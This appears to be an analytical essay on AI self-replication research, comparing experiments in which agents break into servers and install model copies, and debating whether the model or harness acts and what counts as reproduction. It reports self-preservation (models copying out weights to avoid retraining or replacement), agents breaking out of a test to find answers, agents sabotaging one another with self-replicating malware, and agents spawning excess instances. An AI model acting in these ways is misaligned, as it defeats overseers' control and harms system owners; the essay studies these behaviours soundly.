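No model in the full-replication experiments wrote the agent software it copied. The Fudan agents copied the researchers' project folder. Palisade's agents copied existing coding agents, although they also wrote start-up scripts and settings that varied from run to run. The Toronto worm copied the framework its builders had designed.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) came closer to having a model write the means of replication from scratch, but for tiny models that do no useful work. Hintze used Claude Opus 5.5 to write a 1,791-byte program that trains a new language model, with about 1.2 million parameters, to memorise the program's text. The trained model then outputs that text, and a supervising program, which Hintze calls the box, runs this output to train the next model.

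Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 outputs were exact copies, and every error was fatal. Since 72% of the outputs were exact, even two outputs per model would be enough for growth by the calculation above.

Hintze then gave nine leading models a description of the box and asked each to write such a program. Five succeeded, meaning their programs produced models whose offspring also replicated. Two others failed, one was unavailable, and the provider's filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters also succeeded, including Qwen3.6-27B, which had also completed Palisade's chain. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded.

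An open-weight model that can copy itself between servers can also write a small self-replicating program, but these abilities have only been shown separately. The large models wrote replicators for other, much smaller models, and the programs ran in a sandbox without network access, where the sandbox started every new generation. Nobody has yet had Qwen3.6-27B write a harness, switch to it and carry it through a chain of break-ins. This experiment seems feasible, since the model already manages the break-ins with a general-purpose coding agent, and such agents are not very complicated.

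In every test in the table, people also supplied the goal. Other studies, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), examine whether agents copy themselves when something threatens to shut them down. The October 2026 entry is Zhou and Freeman's study, in which GLM-5.2 worked from a separate server.

| Test | Who wrote the harness | Whose weights the agent installed | Who set the goal | Condition of the targets |
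|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center / METR, 2023 | Researchers; one task apparently had the model build a second agent | GPT-J, a small open-weight model | Researchers | Rented cloud server |
| Fudan, December 2024 | Researchers | The agent's own | Researchers | Machine the agent already controlled |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Researchers | The agent's own | Researchers | Container with a graphics processor; credentials supplied |
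| Black and colleagues, 2025 | Researchers | Varied by task; no full cycle | Researchers | Separate prepared tasks |
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models, May 2026 | Developers of existing coding agents | The agent's own | Researchers | Servers with graphics processors, one planted flaw each and no defences |
| Air and colleagues, hosted models, May 2026 | Researchers | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Researchers | Same type of server |
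| *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026 | Researchers; copies could alter it | The worm's own, on machines with a graphics processor | Researchers | 33 virtual machines with planted weaknesses |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026 | Researchers | Llama 3.1 8B, installed by GLM-5.2 | Researchers | Eight emulated Android devices that required no password |
| Hintze, November 2026 | Language models wrote the replicating programs; Opus 5.5 also wrote the box | Newly trained models of about 1.2 million parameters in the main test | Researcher | Sandbox that ran each program; no break-in |

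## Whether the model or the software around it is the actor

After Zhou and Freeman published their study in October 2026, AFP wrote that small AI models might be only months from behaving like a worm, "copying themselves from one internet-connected gadget to the next". Many people describe models this way, but some philosophers and computer scientists would call it a mistake, because a model only computes text and other software does the copying.

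### Ryle's visitor

The usual name for this kind of mistake, "category-mistake" (or "category error"), comes from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle imagines a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time who is shown the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is. It consists of everything the visitor has just seen, working together as one institution, and is not another building next to the others.

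Ryle was attacking the idea that the mind is a separate thing inside the body. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan applied Ryle's phrase "category mistake" to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). A model may give "Burundi" a high probability after "the country to the south of Rwanda is". Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing where Burundi is, and that anyone who confuses the two makes a category mistake. He was writing about knowledge, but the same reasoning extends to action.

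*Transforming Agency* (2024), by the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, concludes that a language model is not an autonomous agent and describes ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". On copying, one commenter on an internet forum writes that language models are "next token predictors, not replicators".

Applied to worms, the argument has four steps:

1. A worm is a running program that copies itself from one computer to another.
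2. A language model is a file of numbers, which an inference server uses to turn text into more text.
3. Such a file carries out nothing.
4. Therefore, "the model spreads" says of the file what is true only of the running system.

The second and third steps are standard engineering, as Anthropic's guide to tool use confirms.

### What the argument proves

The argument that the surrounding software is the actor is sound if "the model" means the weights file. A copy of GLM-5.2 stored on a disk does nothing until software runs it.

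Every program, like a language model, does nothing until something else runs it. WannaCry's file did nothing until an operating system loaded it and a processor carried out its instructions, yet it is not a category error to say that WannaCry spread around the world. When people say that a program does something, they mean that it does it while running.

A defender of the argument could reply that a weights file differs from WannaCry's file, which contained the instructions for finding and infecting other computers. The processor only followed those instructions. Nobody could point to a part of a weights file that lists the steps for copying the weights.

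That is correct, but a simple harness doesn't contain those steps either. The 49-line seed in Xu's experiments runs whatever command the model outputs. In Palisade's experiments, the prompt set the goal of copying, and the model generated the commands in response to what it found on the target. None of the files contained the full procedure for spreading beforehand, and the agent worked it out while running.

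Ryle's example also counts against the view that the harness does all the acting and the model does nothing. That view again picks out a single part, as if Ryle's visitor, told that the university isn't a separate building, concluded that it must be the administration office. The harness can do no more by itself than the model can. If the inference server sends no reply, the loop stops at its first step.

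As one exception, the forum commenter says a model could become a replicator if its training text contained the code for a language model in just the right way. Hintze's tiny models come close because they learn to output the program that trains the next model, but they still need a supervising program to run that output.

If we say "the agent spreads" instead of "the model spreads", the claim is that a running agent can copy its parts to another machine and start them there, as Qwen3.6-27B and its harness did on Palisade's servers. None of the four steps counts against this claim. The first defines a worm as a running program, and an agent includes a running program. The change of wording would not reduce the harm to people whose servers the agent took over.

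The correction is still useful because it makes people specify which parts were copied. The Opus 4.6 agents in Palisade's tests left Qwen's weights on the machines they broke into, so "Opus copied itself" is false on any reading. AFP's phrase "copying themselves" has a similar problem if a reader applies it to Anthropic's emulated network, where GLM-5.2 directed the work and the new machines ran Llama.

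It also helps to separate spreading from acting. A rumour spreads although the rumour itself does nothing, because people repeat it. In this sense, the weights of a popular open-weight model have already spread to a great many computers, through ordinary downloads. The text of a prompt worm spreads in the same way, while the victims' agents do the acting. So it can be literally true that a model spreads, but that says nothing about what is causing the spread. (Whether a thing that spreads with outside help also reproduces itself is a separate question.)

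Some researchers also object to the word "agent". Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that people design and deploy these systems as if they were normal agents, able to keep coherent goals and act with a measure of intention. They think the systems inherit too many of the models' structural problems, such as hallucinations and unpredictability, to be agents in that sense. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent would follow a plan of its own for months. But a worm can spread without coherent goals, as WannaCry did.

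### Five candidates for the actor

Even if only a running system can act, it is unclear where that system begins and ends, and whether one part of it deserves most of the credit or blame. Different people identify the actor as the model, the harness, the two together, the character described in the prompt, or the person who launched the system.

The case for calling the model the actor is that it makes nearly all the choices. A simple harness doesn't choose which machine to examine or which command to try. Agents that use the same model also tend to choose alike, which suggests that the choices come from the weights. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents had to write short fiction on any subject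 they liked, and several, in different runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Copies of a worm would presumably share habits like these, so the same bad decision could turn up on thousands of machines.

But a hosted model serves many agents at once. If the model were the actor, the same actor might be breaking into a server for one customer while correcting a school essay for another. The model would retain nothing from either job, and any plan longer than a single reply exists only in the text that the harness stores. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which three agents on the same model sabotaged one another's work, which would mean that the model was sabotaging itself if it were the actor.

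The harness is a better candidate for the actor by the standards of ordinary computer security. It is the process that opens connections, holds permissions and writes files, and an investigator who examined an infected machine would see it doing so. The abstract of *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* fits this view. It describes a worm that "parasitically" uses infected machines to run language models, which makes the model one of the worm's tools.

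The weakness of this answer is that most harnesses are general-purpose programs. Most people use Codex CLI, which Palisade used in some of its tests, for harmless programming work. The same code can attack a server or fix a typo, depending on the model's replies, so someone who knew only the harness could not tell which it would do.

Taking the model and harness together solves both problems. *Scaffolded LLMs* calls a system a language agent only if it has software that lets it act and uses that software to do so, which means neither the model nor the harness qualifies alone. The essay calls a system that has the software but doesn't behave as an agent a "broken language agent". The line between model and harness may also become harder to draw. *your software should build itself* proposes a system in which the harness is part of the programming language the agent writes in, so an agent that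 changed the language would also change its own harness.

It is harder to say where the combined system ends. An agent can't run without an inference server, an operating system and a processor, but it would be odd to count all of these as parts of the actor. In some of Palisade's tests, one agent broke in and a second did the copying. Whether that makes one actor or two is partly a matter of convention, as it is when a company acts through a subsidiary. For a worm, a practical rule is to count whatever has to be sent or installed for the process to continue on the next machine. That includes the weights and the harness but not a graphics processor that is already there.

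The fourth candidate is the character that the prompt describes. Anthropic writes that agents differ only in their context, scaffolding and underlying model. If two agents have the same scaffolding and model, any lasting difference between them must be in the text of their context. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, proposes describing a chatbot as playing a character. On this view, the words belong to the character, roughly as Hamlet's lines belong to Hamlet and not to the performer, and the same model could play many other characters.

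*Personality self-replicators* applies a similar idea to copying by contrasting a personality that copies itself with a model that copies itself. If BobClaw, the agent that rented a server for its owner Alice, moved to another company's model and kept its files, Alice would probably still call it BobClaw. She would be less likely to if it kept the model but lost the files.

A description of a character such as Hamlet has effects only when a model continues the text and a harness carries out the result. Shanahan and his co-authors recognise that role play with tools can do real damage, and they remark that someone tricked by an agent into sending money would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part. An agent can also work with almost no character. Xu's seed completed around half of its tasks with a system prompt of only a few sentences.

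A court would look for the person who launched the worm. Robert Morris, who released the Morris worm in 1988, was found guilty in 1990, even though it copied itself far more often than he had planned. Chandrasekaran also focuses on people, and considers attackers who use AI to be the bigger threat currently.

The person who launches a worm supplies its purpose but may know very little about the steps it takes. The Toronto worm built attacks from newly published advisories, and its makers could not have listed those attacks in advance. A worm could also keep spreading after the police had arrested its launcher, and it would be strange to say that the jailed launcher was breaking into each new server.

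These answers conflict less than they seem to, because people look for an actor for different reasons. Someone who wants to assign blame should usually look for whoever launched the agent. Someone who wants to predict the next command needs to know the model and the current context, and an administrator who wants to stop the attack has to end a process on a particular machine. If the claim is that something copies itself from machine to machine, the best answer is the running agent, meaning the model and harness together with their instructions, because no part of it can do the copying alone and nothing else has to move.

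### Changing one part at a time

An experiment can at least measure how much a part matters by replacing it and keeping everything else the same. Palisade's study includes a fairly clean test of this kind. Air and colleagues ran all six hosted models in the same custom harness and had each install the same weights, so only the model changed within that group.

The opposite test keeps the same model and changes the harness. Air and colleagues report no such test for replication, but the experiments on self-edited harnesses include two on other tasks.

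| Kept the same | Replaced | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's custom harness | Claude Opus 4 by Opus 4.6 | Break in and install a working copy | 6% → 81% |
| Palisade's custom harness | GPT-5 by GPT-5.4 | Break in and install a working copy | 0% → 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The Darwin Gödel Machine's first harness by its evolved one | Programming | 19.0% → 59.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex by the harness Luna had edited for five rounds | Mixed tasks | 54.77% → 37.24% |

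In Palisade's tests, switching to a newer model in an unchanged harness added 75 percentage points for Claude and 33 for GPT, excluding refusals. These gains came from the models or from any software the providers run alongside them, which customers cannot see or hold constant.

The last two rows show that a harness can also make a large difference, in either direction. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the model is worth 75 points and the harness 40. The tasks are different, and even for a single task the two contributions don't simply add up. Suppose that a team tested two models in two harnesses and got these invented success rates:

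| | Simple harness | Elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 5% | 45% |
| Stronger model | 70% | 80% |

Switching from the weaker model in the simple harness to the stronger model in the elaborate one adds 75 points. If the team changes the model first, that change adds 65 points and the harness change adds the other 10. If it changes the harness first, the harness change adds 40 points and the model change adds 35. The harness's share of the improvement is therefore 13% or 53%, depending only on the order, and there is no reason to prefer either order.

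Real systems may well behave like this. The Toronto team built its elaborate harness because small models made so many mistakes without one, whereas Opus 4.6 reached 81% with a single tool for running commands. At the extreme, it makes no sense to ask what share of the success comes from the model and what share from the harness, because removing either one reduces the success rate to zero.

### Why a large share of the cause is not yet agency

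If further tests found that the model accounted for nearly all the difference between success and failure, it would be the most important part of the system, but that wouldn't make it an agent. EternalBlue, the exploit in WannaCry, accounted for most of that worm's reach, but nobody concludes that the exploit was the attacker.

What has to be added is disputed, but on one influential view it is very little. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can treat a system as an agent whenever the best way to predict it is to assume that it has beliefs and goals, an approach he called taking the intentional stance. An administrator who assumes that the Toronto worm "wants" to reach other machines will predict its behaviour far better than one who studies its billions of weights. This view supports treating the running agent as the actor, since a prediction based on the model alone would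 miss both the goal and what the agent has discovered so far. But the standard is so low that Dennett was willing to apply it, in a minimal way, even to a thermostat.

Other accounts require an agent to have something at stake. The essay *does robust agency require a self* starts from the fact that thinking uses time and resources, and that too little thinking at the wrong moment can do even more harm. For a ship's navigator, for example, a delay of a few hours could lead to a wreck. The essay concludes that an agent needs a self that bears these losses and weighs them against the benefits. Even a bacterium, which has no nervous system, regulates its own behaviour through feedback.

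Barandiaran and Almendros argue that an agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its environment. They argue that a language model fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. It fails the first most clearly, because writing a reply doesn't change its weights.

An agent that copies and edits itself does somewhat better on these tests than a model in a chat window. Its activity produces the next copy, and if it damages its harness, its later work suffers. But it can still be very bad at looking after itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, responded to the damage from its own edits by making more edits.

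A worm could survive such mistakes better than a single agent, because damaged copies would stop while the others carried on. A population of copies could therefore persist even if no single copy did anything to preserve itself.

A program can count as a worm whether or not these disputes are settled. WannaCry met none of the demanding conditions and still infected computers around the world. The disputes matter more for Barandiaran and Almendros's second condition, the source of the goals, because an agent that generated its own goals might start copying itself without being told to.

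### Who supplies the goal

In all the experiments on full replication, researchers told the agent to copy itself. Even in Palisade's chain, the agent on the third new machine was working from instructions a person had written.

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether an agent would copy itself without being asked to. In the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent was responsible for a service running on a cluster, a group of computers under common management. Requests arrived faster than the service could handle them, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Its instructions didn't mention copying, but they referred it to a manual of cluster operations. The researchers counted it as replication if the agent started at least one new instance of itself.

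The researchers tested 21 models and settings ten times each. Ten of the 21 replicated in every trial and three never did. The researchers also recorded whether an agent started more instances than the job required. Qwen2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, launching 66 new instances in total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with and without extended thinking) and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded the requirement and launched 20 instances each.

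The researchers attribute "autonomous intent" to the agents because nobody had asked them to replicate. That description seems too strong. Starting more instances is the normal response to an overloaded service, and Kubernetes, the program that managed this cluster, has a standard function that does this by a fixed rule, without a language model. The researchers also counted the task as complete only when at least three instances were running, so the agent was using the obvious method to reach a goal that people had set. The excess copies from Qwen2.5-72B are more worrying, because the task didn't require them.

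The agents also differed in what they copied. Agents using open-weight models ran on machines with graphics processors, which could hold the weights. Agents using hosted models accessed them over the network, so each new instance was another copy of the agent service, and the weights stayed with the provider.

In a follow-up test, the researchers kept the same model and software and changed only the instructions. They added a sentence that barred the agent from using or interfering with the cluster's resources. In a second variant, they also threatened to shut the agent down and replace it if it failed. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent replicated.

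| Model | Original instructions | With the ban | With the ban and the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (no extended thinking) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B (no extended thinking) | 100% | 90% | 90% |

One sentence in the prompt stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet completely and o4-mini most of the time. For these two models, the prompt's wording made about as much difference as a generation of model development did in Palisade's tests. The same sentence had little or no effect on the other two models, so the influence of the instructions depends on the model.

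The researchers suggest that pressure to survive made o4-mini more willing to break the ban. The evidence for this is very weak, because the rates of 20% and 30% represent only two and three trials out of ten.

The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* adds a harsher test. The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down instances of it. With 18 of the 21 model configurations, the agent launched at least one new instance in some trials. The only lasting solution was to set the service up separately, and only seven configurations ever did so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking did best, at 70%. Most of the others kept adding instances where the process was removing them.

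The report describes behaviour in this scenario as driven by survival, but the instructions made staying available the agent's main task. The test therefore can't distinguish an agent trying to survive from one following instructions. Most of the agents did poorly at this task, but all the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones might well find the solution more often.

Other experiments gave the model a reason to copy itself elsewhere rather than a task that required it. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In these controlled tests, it copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They also cite a study in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that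 they would be replaced. Nobody asked the models to copy themselves in either study, but the researchers had built the situation that prompted it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing and finds that there is "not yet evidence" that models attempt to replicate spontaneously. This is consistent with the experiments above if "spontaneously" means without a task or a threat that makes copying useful. The institute also warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would try to replicate of its own accord. Scores on its ability tests rose greatly over those two years, but it still found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, so higher scores are not evidence that models have become more inclined to replicate. The finding is a year old, however, and covers only what the institute's testers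 could observe.

Since then, agents have done other things that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models got out of an internal test and broke into systems at the model host Hugging Face. According to AFP, they were apparently looking for the test's answers. People had set the task, and the agents seem to have come up with the break-in as a way to do well on it. AFP did not report that the agents copied themselves.

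Anthropic's August 2026 study of three agents working against one another involves copying. The researchers started three agents on the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each agent to translate the same Python program into a different language and didn't mention the other agents. Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work.

All the models tested quickly treated the interference as deliberate. The agents began to sabotage one another, locking one another out and releasing programs that repeatedly stopped their rivals' work. Anthropic reports that they used increasingly aggressive "self-replicating malware", although their instructions contained nothing about attacking anyone or copying anything.

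How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each one, all in Claude Code and each lasting up to four hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had already locked out the others. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a person to decide. Here again, only the model changed while the harness and task stayed the same, but the change affected how the agents behaved in a conflict rather than how much they could do.

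People caused the conflict by giving the agents incompatible tasks, and Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use. But the agents themselves chose self-copying as a means, which makes this better evidence of unrequested replication than the Shanghai tests, where making more copies was the normal way to do the job.

The agents had written ordinary malicious programs, which multiplied without copying the model. Anthropic describes no attempt by any of the agents to copy weights, a harness or agent files to another machine. Such programs don't need a model once they are running, so switching off all three agents would not necessarily have stopped them.

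## Whether a system that relies on outside machinery reproduces itself

The agents in Palisade's tests copied weights, a harness and instructions to other servers, each of which already had a processor, an operating system and a power supply. A sceptic could therefore accept that the running agent is the actor and still deny that it reproduced itself, because it copied only files and relied on existing machines to run them.

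No living thing makes everything it needs. Any useful definition of reproduction therefore has to allow some outside help, but it is hard to decide how much.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His design had a constructor that builds any machine from a description of it, a copier that duplicates any description, a controller that operates both, and a description of these three parts.

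If φ(X) is the description of a machine X, and D is the constructor, copier and controller together, the complete machine is

E = D + φ(D)

The controller has the constructor read φ(D) and build a new D. It then has the copier duplicate φ(D), attaches the duplicate to the new D and releases the resulting D + φ(D), which is a second E.

The machine uses its description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. If the constructor also had to build the description, the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Because the copier copies the description separately, φ(D) only has to describe D. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide.

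Von Neumann assumed that the constructor had a supply of ready-made parts, and he recognised that the choice of parts could make the problem trivial. If the supply included finished halves of the machine, for example, the machine could "reproduce" by joining two of them. The sceptic raises a similar objection to AI worms, because the computer a worm runs on is a very complicated part to find ready-made.

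### How well the scheme fits a worm

A weight-based replicator has something that corresponds to each part of von Neumann's machine, but it doesn't bring all of them along.

| Von Neumann's part | Closest match in a weight-based replicator | Where the new machine gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The files that hold the weights, inference server, harness and instructions | From the old machine or a public website |
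| Copier | Ordinary file-transfer software | Usually already there |
| Constructor | The operating system and processor, which turn the files into a running agent | Already there |
| Controller | The agent on the old machine, which decides when to copy, install and start | Its own agent, once that is running |

The files are used in both of the ways that von Neumann described. A transfer program copies them byte by byte without interpreting them, and the new machine then loads and runs them. As in his scheme, a fault in the files passes to every later copy, while one that arises in a running program usually disappears when the program restarts.

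Of the parts of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, the constructor is the one a worm matches least. The constructor assembles a new machine, whereas a worm changes what is stored on a computer that somebody else built.

The weights aren't a description in von Neumann's sense either. They don't specify the harness or even themselves, and an agent can copy them only because they are a file. Von Neumann needed a separate description because a machine can't easily examine its own working parts without disturbing them, but reading a digital file doesn't change it. Hintze's tiny models come closer to von Neumann's original scheme, since each outputs the program that trains the next.

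An agent can also rely on an outside service to copy the model. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent sent the weights directly from the old machine to the new one. In a smaller number, most often with Opus 4.6, it found that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face. Air and colleagues say that nobody had suggested this. The new machine still ended up with the same files, but the largest of them, the weights, came from a company's website rather than from the old machine.

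### A model that designs a processor

A worm can't make a processor, but a model may be able to design one. In a January 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 designed a processor to run a small language model. In von Neumann's terms, a design is a description, so the experiment tests how much of φ(D) a model can write for the processor, which every worm needs but none can build.

In other work, an agent took two simple 32-bit processors from design code to finished layouts for an older manufacturing process, then adapted one of them to a newer process. The designs passed all 40 standard tests for processors of this type. The four runs together took 2 hours and 34 minutes and cost $9.80 in model replies.

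Such a processor would be far too slow for the models in the replication experiments. The first two layouts were designed for 100 million steps a second. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce a token, so even at one multiplication per step, each token would take 80 seconds.

A faster processor design would still be only a file. Somebody has to send the layout to a chip factory, which then acts as the constructor. Some chips have circuits that a user can rearrange by loading a file, so a worm could in principle carry a processor design and install it on one. But that chip would then be the outside machinery. Opus 4.5 also designed its processor for a small model, so at best it prepared a machine for another model to run on.

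### Simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds, based partly on where the machinery for reproduction is. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, contains the machinery and takes only energy and raw materials from outside. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, has parts, such as cells, that can themselves reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends on machinery outside itself. A virus carries genes but cannot make proteins, so it enters a cell, whose machinery makes the parts of new viruses.

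Viruses rely on their hosts' cells to reproduce, yet they have descendants, pass on their genes and evolve. Relying on outside machinery is therefore not by itself a reason to deny that something reproduces. It is more useful to ask what outside machinery each kind of worm relies on.

| | What it brings | What it borrows at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worm | Its program | An operating system and a processor |
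| Prompt worm | A passage of text | A complete agent that is already running |
| Copied agent | Agent files and usually a harness | A computer and access to a hosted model |
| Weight-based replicator | Weights, inference server, harness and instructions | An operating system and a processor, with enough memory for the model |

Strictly, all four are scaffolded, because a processor that carries out instructions is machinery rather than raw material. A sceptic who argues that a weight-based replicator doesn't reproduce because it borrows a processor would have to say the same of WannaCry.

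The prompt worm is most like a virus, and the weight-based replicator is closest to a bacterium. Relying on more outside machinery doesn't make a worm weaker. A virus can be tiny because the cell it infects supplies most of the machinery for copying it, and a prompt worm can fit in an email because the system it infects does the same. A weight-based replicator relies on less outside machinery, but it has to find computers that can hold several gigabytes of weights.

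Anthropic's fifteen television boxes, which ran one model together, are not a collective reproducer in Godfrey-Smith's sense. The parts of a collective reproducer must be able to reproduce by themselves, and a box with two of the model's thirty layers can't. Together the boxes are more like a single organism. A network of complete agents that could each copy itself would be a better candidate, provided that the network also produced new networks.

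The distinction can be extended from reproduction to agency. A scaffolded agent would be something that achieves a goal by using goal-directed machinery that belongs to something else. A person with a hammer is not an example, because the hammer has no goals and the person could find another tool. The text of a prompt worm fits better, because it contains a goal but has no effect until an agent reads it. The agent's model and harness could pursue many goals but have none without instructions, which the text supplies.

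This helps explain why people disagree about who the actor is in a prompt worm, but the term easily covers too much. Suppose someone leaves a book on a bench with a request to read it and pass it on. The book may travel a long way through other people's efforts, but it would be odd to call it an agent. Viruses reproduce through outside machinery without being agents, so showing that a worm reproduces doesn't settle whether it is an agent.

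### What researchers count as a copy

Researchers who measure self-replication have to decide how much outside help to allow, and they have drawn the line in different places.

Palisade counts an agent as replicating itself if it copies its prompts, weights and harness and gets the new model answering requests, even if the new model doesn't make another copy. In a stricter version of the test, which is closer to what a worm must do, the agent that installed the copy also had to start the next attack from the new machine. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B managed this in 2 of 32 runs (6%), compared with 9 of 47 (19%) under the usual rule. With so few successes, chance may explain much of the gap.

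*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives a stricter written definition, under which an agent replicates itself if it deploys a complete working replica by copying its weights, application code and runtime environment to other machines or clusters, without human supervision. The laboratory's tests were looser, because new instances inside the same cluster counted and agents using hosted models didn't have to copy any weights. In the test with repeated shutdowns, 18 of the 21 model configurations replicated if any new instance counts, but only 7 did if the agent must set up the service separately. Neither figure shows how many would meet the written definition.

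For self-replication, the benchmark *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) requires a running copy that also persists and works in different computing environments. It rates replication and persistence on separate scales from 0 to 5. The replication scale runs from copying a file in the same folder to managing copies across many systems. The persistence scale runs from a program that stops when its parent does to one that survives in the hardware.

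The benchmark's five tasks reach only level 2 on each scale:

- copy the agent's code or binary within a folder
- start a new process
- leave a process running in the background
- schedule a program to restart at intervals
- copy the agent's code or binary into a neighbouring container.

Eight models passed 26 of these 40 model–task combinations, or 65%. Each result seems to come from a single run.

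These tasks fall well short of the definition. Some of them require only a harmless command or script, and the copy in the neighbouring container doesn't have to run. None of the tasks mentions weights. The containers had about 1 GB of disk space by default, enough for at most 2 billion parameters at 4 bits each, so a leading model couldn't have copied its weights into one.

SOCK's overall score also shouldn't be used to rank models by how well they can replicate. Raizada and colleagues describe it as a measure of efficiency. It rewards speed, low use of resources and few detectable events, and it gives partial credit for failed attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all five tasks but came last with 7.58 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two and shared first place with 52.76. The score also combines the tasks with a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. For example,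 three scores of 60 and two of 0.4 have an ordinary average of 36 but a geometric mean of about 8.

The three definitions matter most when a large model installs a smaller one, as GLM-5.2 did with Llama and Opus 4.6 did with Qwen.

| Source of the definition | Under the written definition | Under the rules of its own test |
|---|---|---|
| SOCK | Fails, because the new system is not a running copy of the original | Passes the copying tasks if the agent also copies its own code |
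| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Fails, because the weights are different | Fails, because only new instances of the agent's own service count |
| Palisade | Fails, because the agent did not copy its own weights | Passes, because the installed model only has to answer requests |

Under all three written definitions, the large model has not replicated itself. Palisade's 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 measures how often the model could break in and install Qwen, as stated in the paper. Readers who see only the title could easily mistake it for the rate at which Opus copied itself.

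These runs make more sense if Qwen is treated as the reproducer. Qwen's weights and harness were on the first machine, and Opus put a working copy of them on the second. The Qwen system therefore reproduced with Opus as its scaffolding, much as a virus reproduces with the help of a cell.

### Bailey's objection

Michael Bailey, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, objected in October 2026 to the way Anthropic described its television-box study. He has studied worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a 2017 paper on the Mirai botnet that Anthropic cites. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says he expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will take the form Anthropic describes.

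Bailey's main point is that Anthropic's system sharded the model, or split it across several devices. An ordinary worm puts an exact copy of its code on a new machine and starts it there, but each machine in Anthropic's system held only part of the model. Bailey says this is "not full propagation", so calling the system self-replicating, like a worm or a virus, is misleading. He thinks a real AI botnet would work more like a dropper, malware that gains a foothold on a device and then installs other code. Each device would receive a small coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

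Bailey also says that worms can be polymorphic, changing their behaviour and the features that security software uses to recognise them. He thinks an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do this. Anthropic did not try retraining, and the closest it came was having copies leave notes for their successors.

Bailey also considers the adaptability less new than Anthropic suggests. Mirai already ran on routers and cameras with different processors, although people had to prepare a version for each type. A model could take over that work, but he doesn't think Anthropic showed this convincingly. He expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders rather than make new kinds of attack possible.

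Bailey is right that no television box received a copy of the whole system. In Anthropic's separate replication test, each emulated device did receive a complete model, but GLM-5.2 was installing Llama rather than itself. Bailey's conclusion that the system didn't copy itself therefore holds because the installed model was a different one, not because of sharding. The conclusion doesn't extend to AI worms in general, since Qwen3.6-27B installed its own weights and harness on every server in Palisade's chain.

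His claim about retraining seems too strong. An agent can change how it behaves without changing its weights, by editing its harness, scripts and notes. Palisade's copies differed in their start-up scripts, folder locations and configuration files, and agents used several methods to transfer the weights. The weights are a better target for security software, since most copies would hold the same file of several gigabytes.

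### Can a network reproduce as a whole?

The best reply to the point about sharding is that a network can reproduce even if no single device does. Suppose a model running across fifteen devices takes over fifteen more. The system has reproduced if the new devices hold a full set of layers, a harness and the instructions, and keep running after someone switches off the first fifteen. If they only hold backup components for the first group, the system has grown.

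According to AFP, Zhou and Freeman likened the spread to a slowly multiplying swarm of fruit flies, which are separate individuals. They also compared it to a slime mould, which can grow as a single body. A split model has not yet spread in either way, because the researchers set up the boxes themselves.

A network of infected devices may cause harm by growing, even if it doesn't reproduce itself, because the owner of a television box that has joined a botnet has the same problem either way. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that such a network could keep growing if its devices infected enough others.

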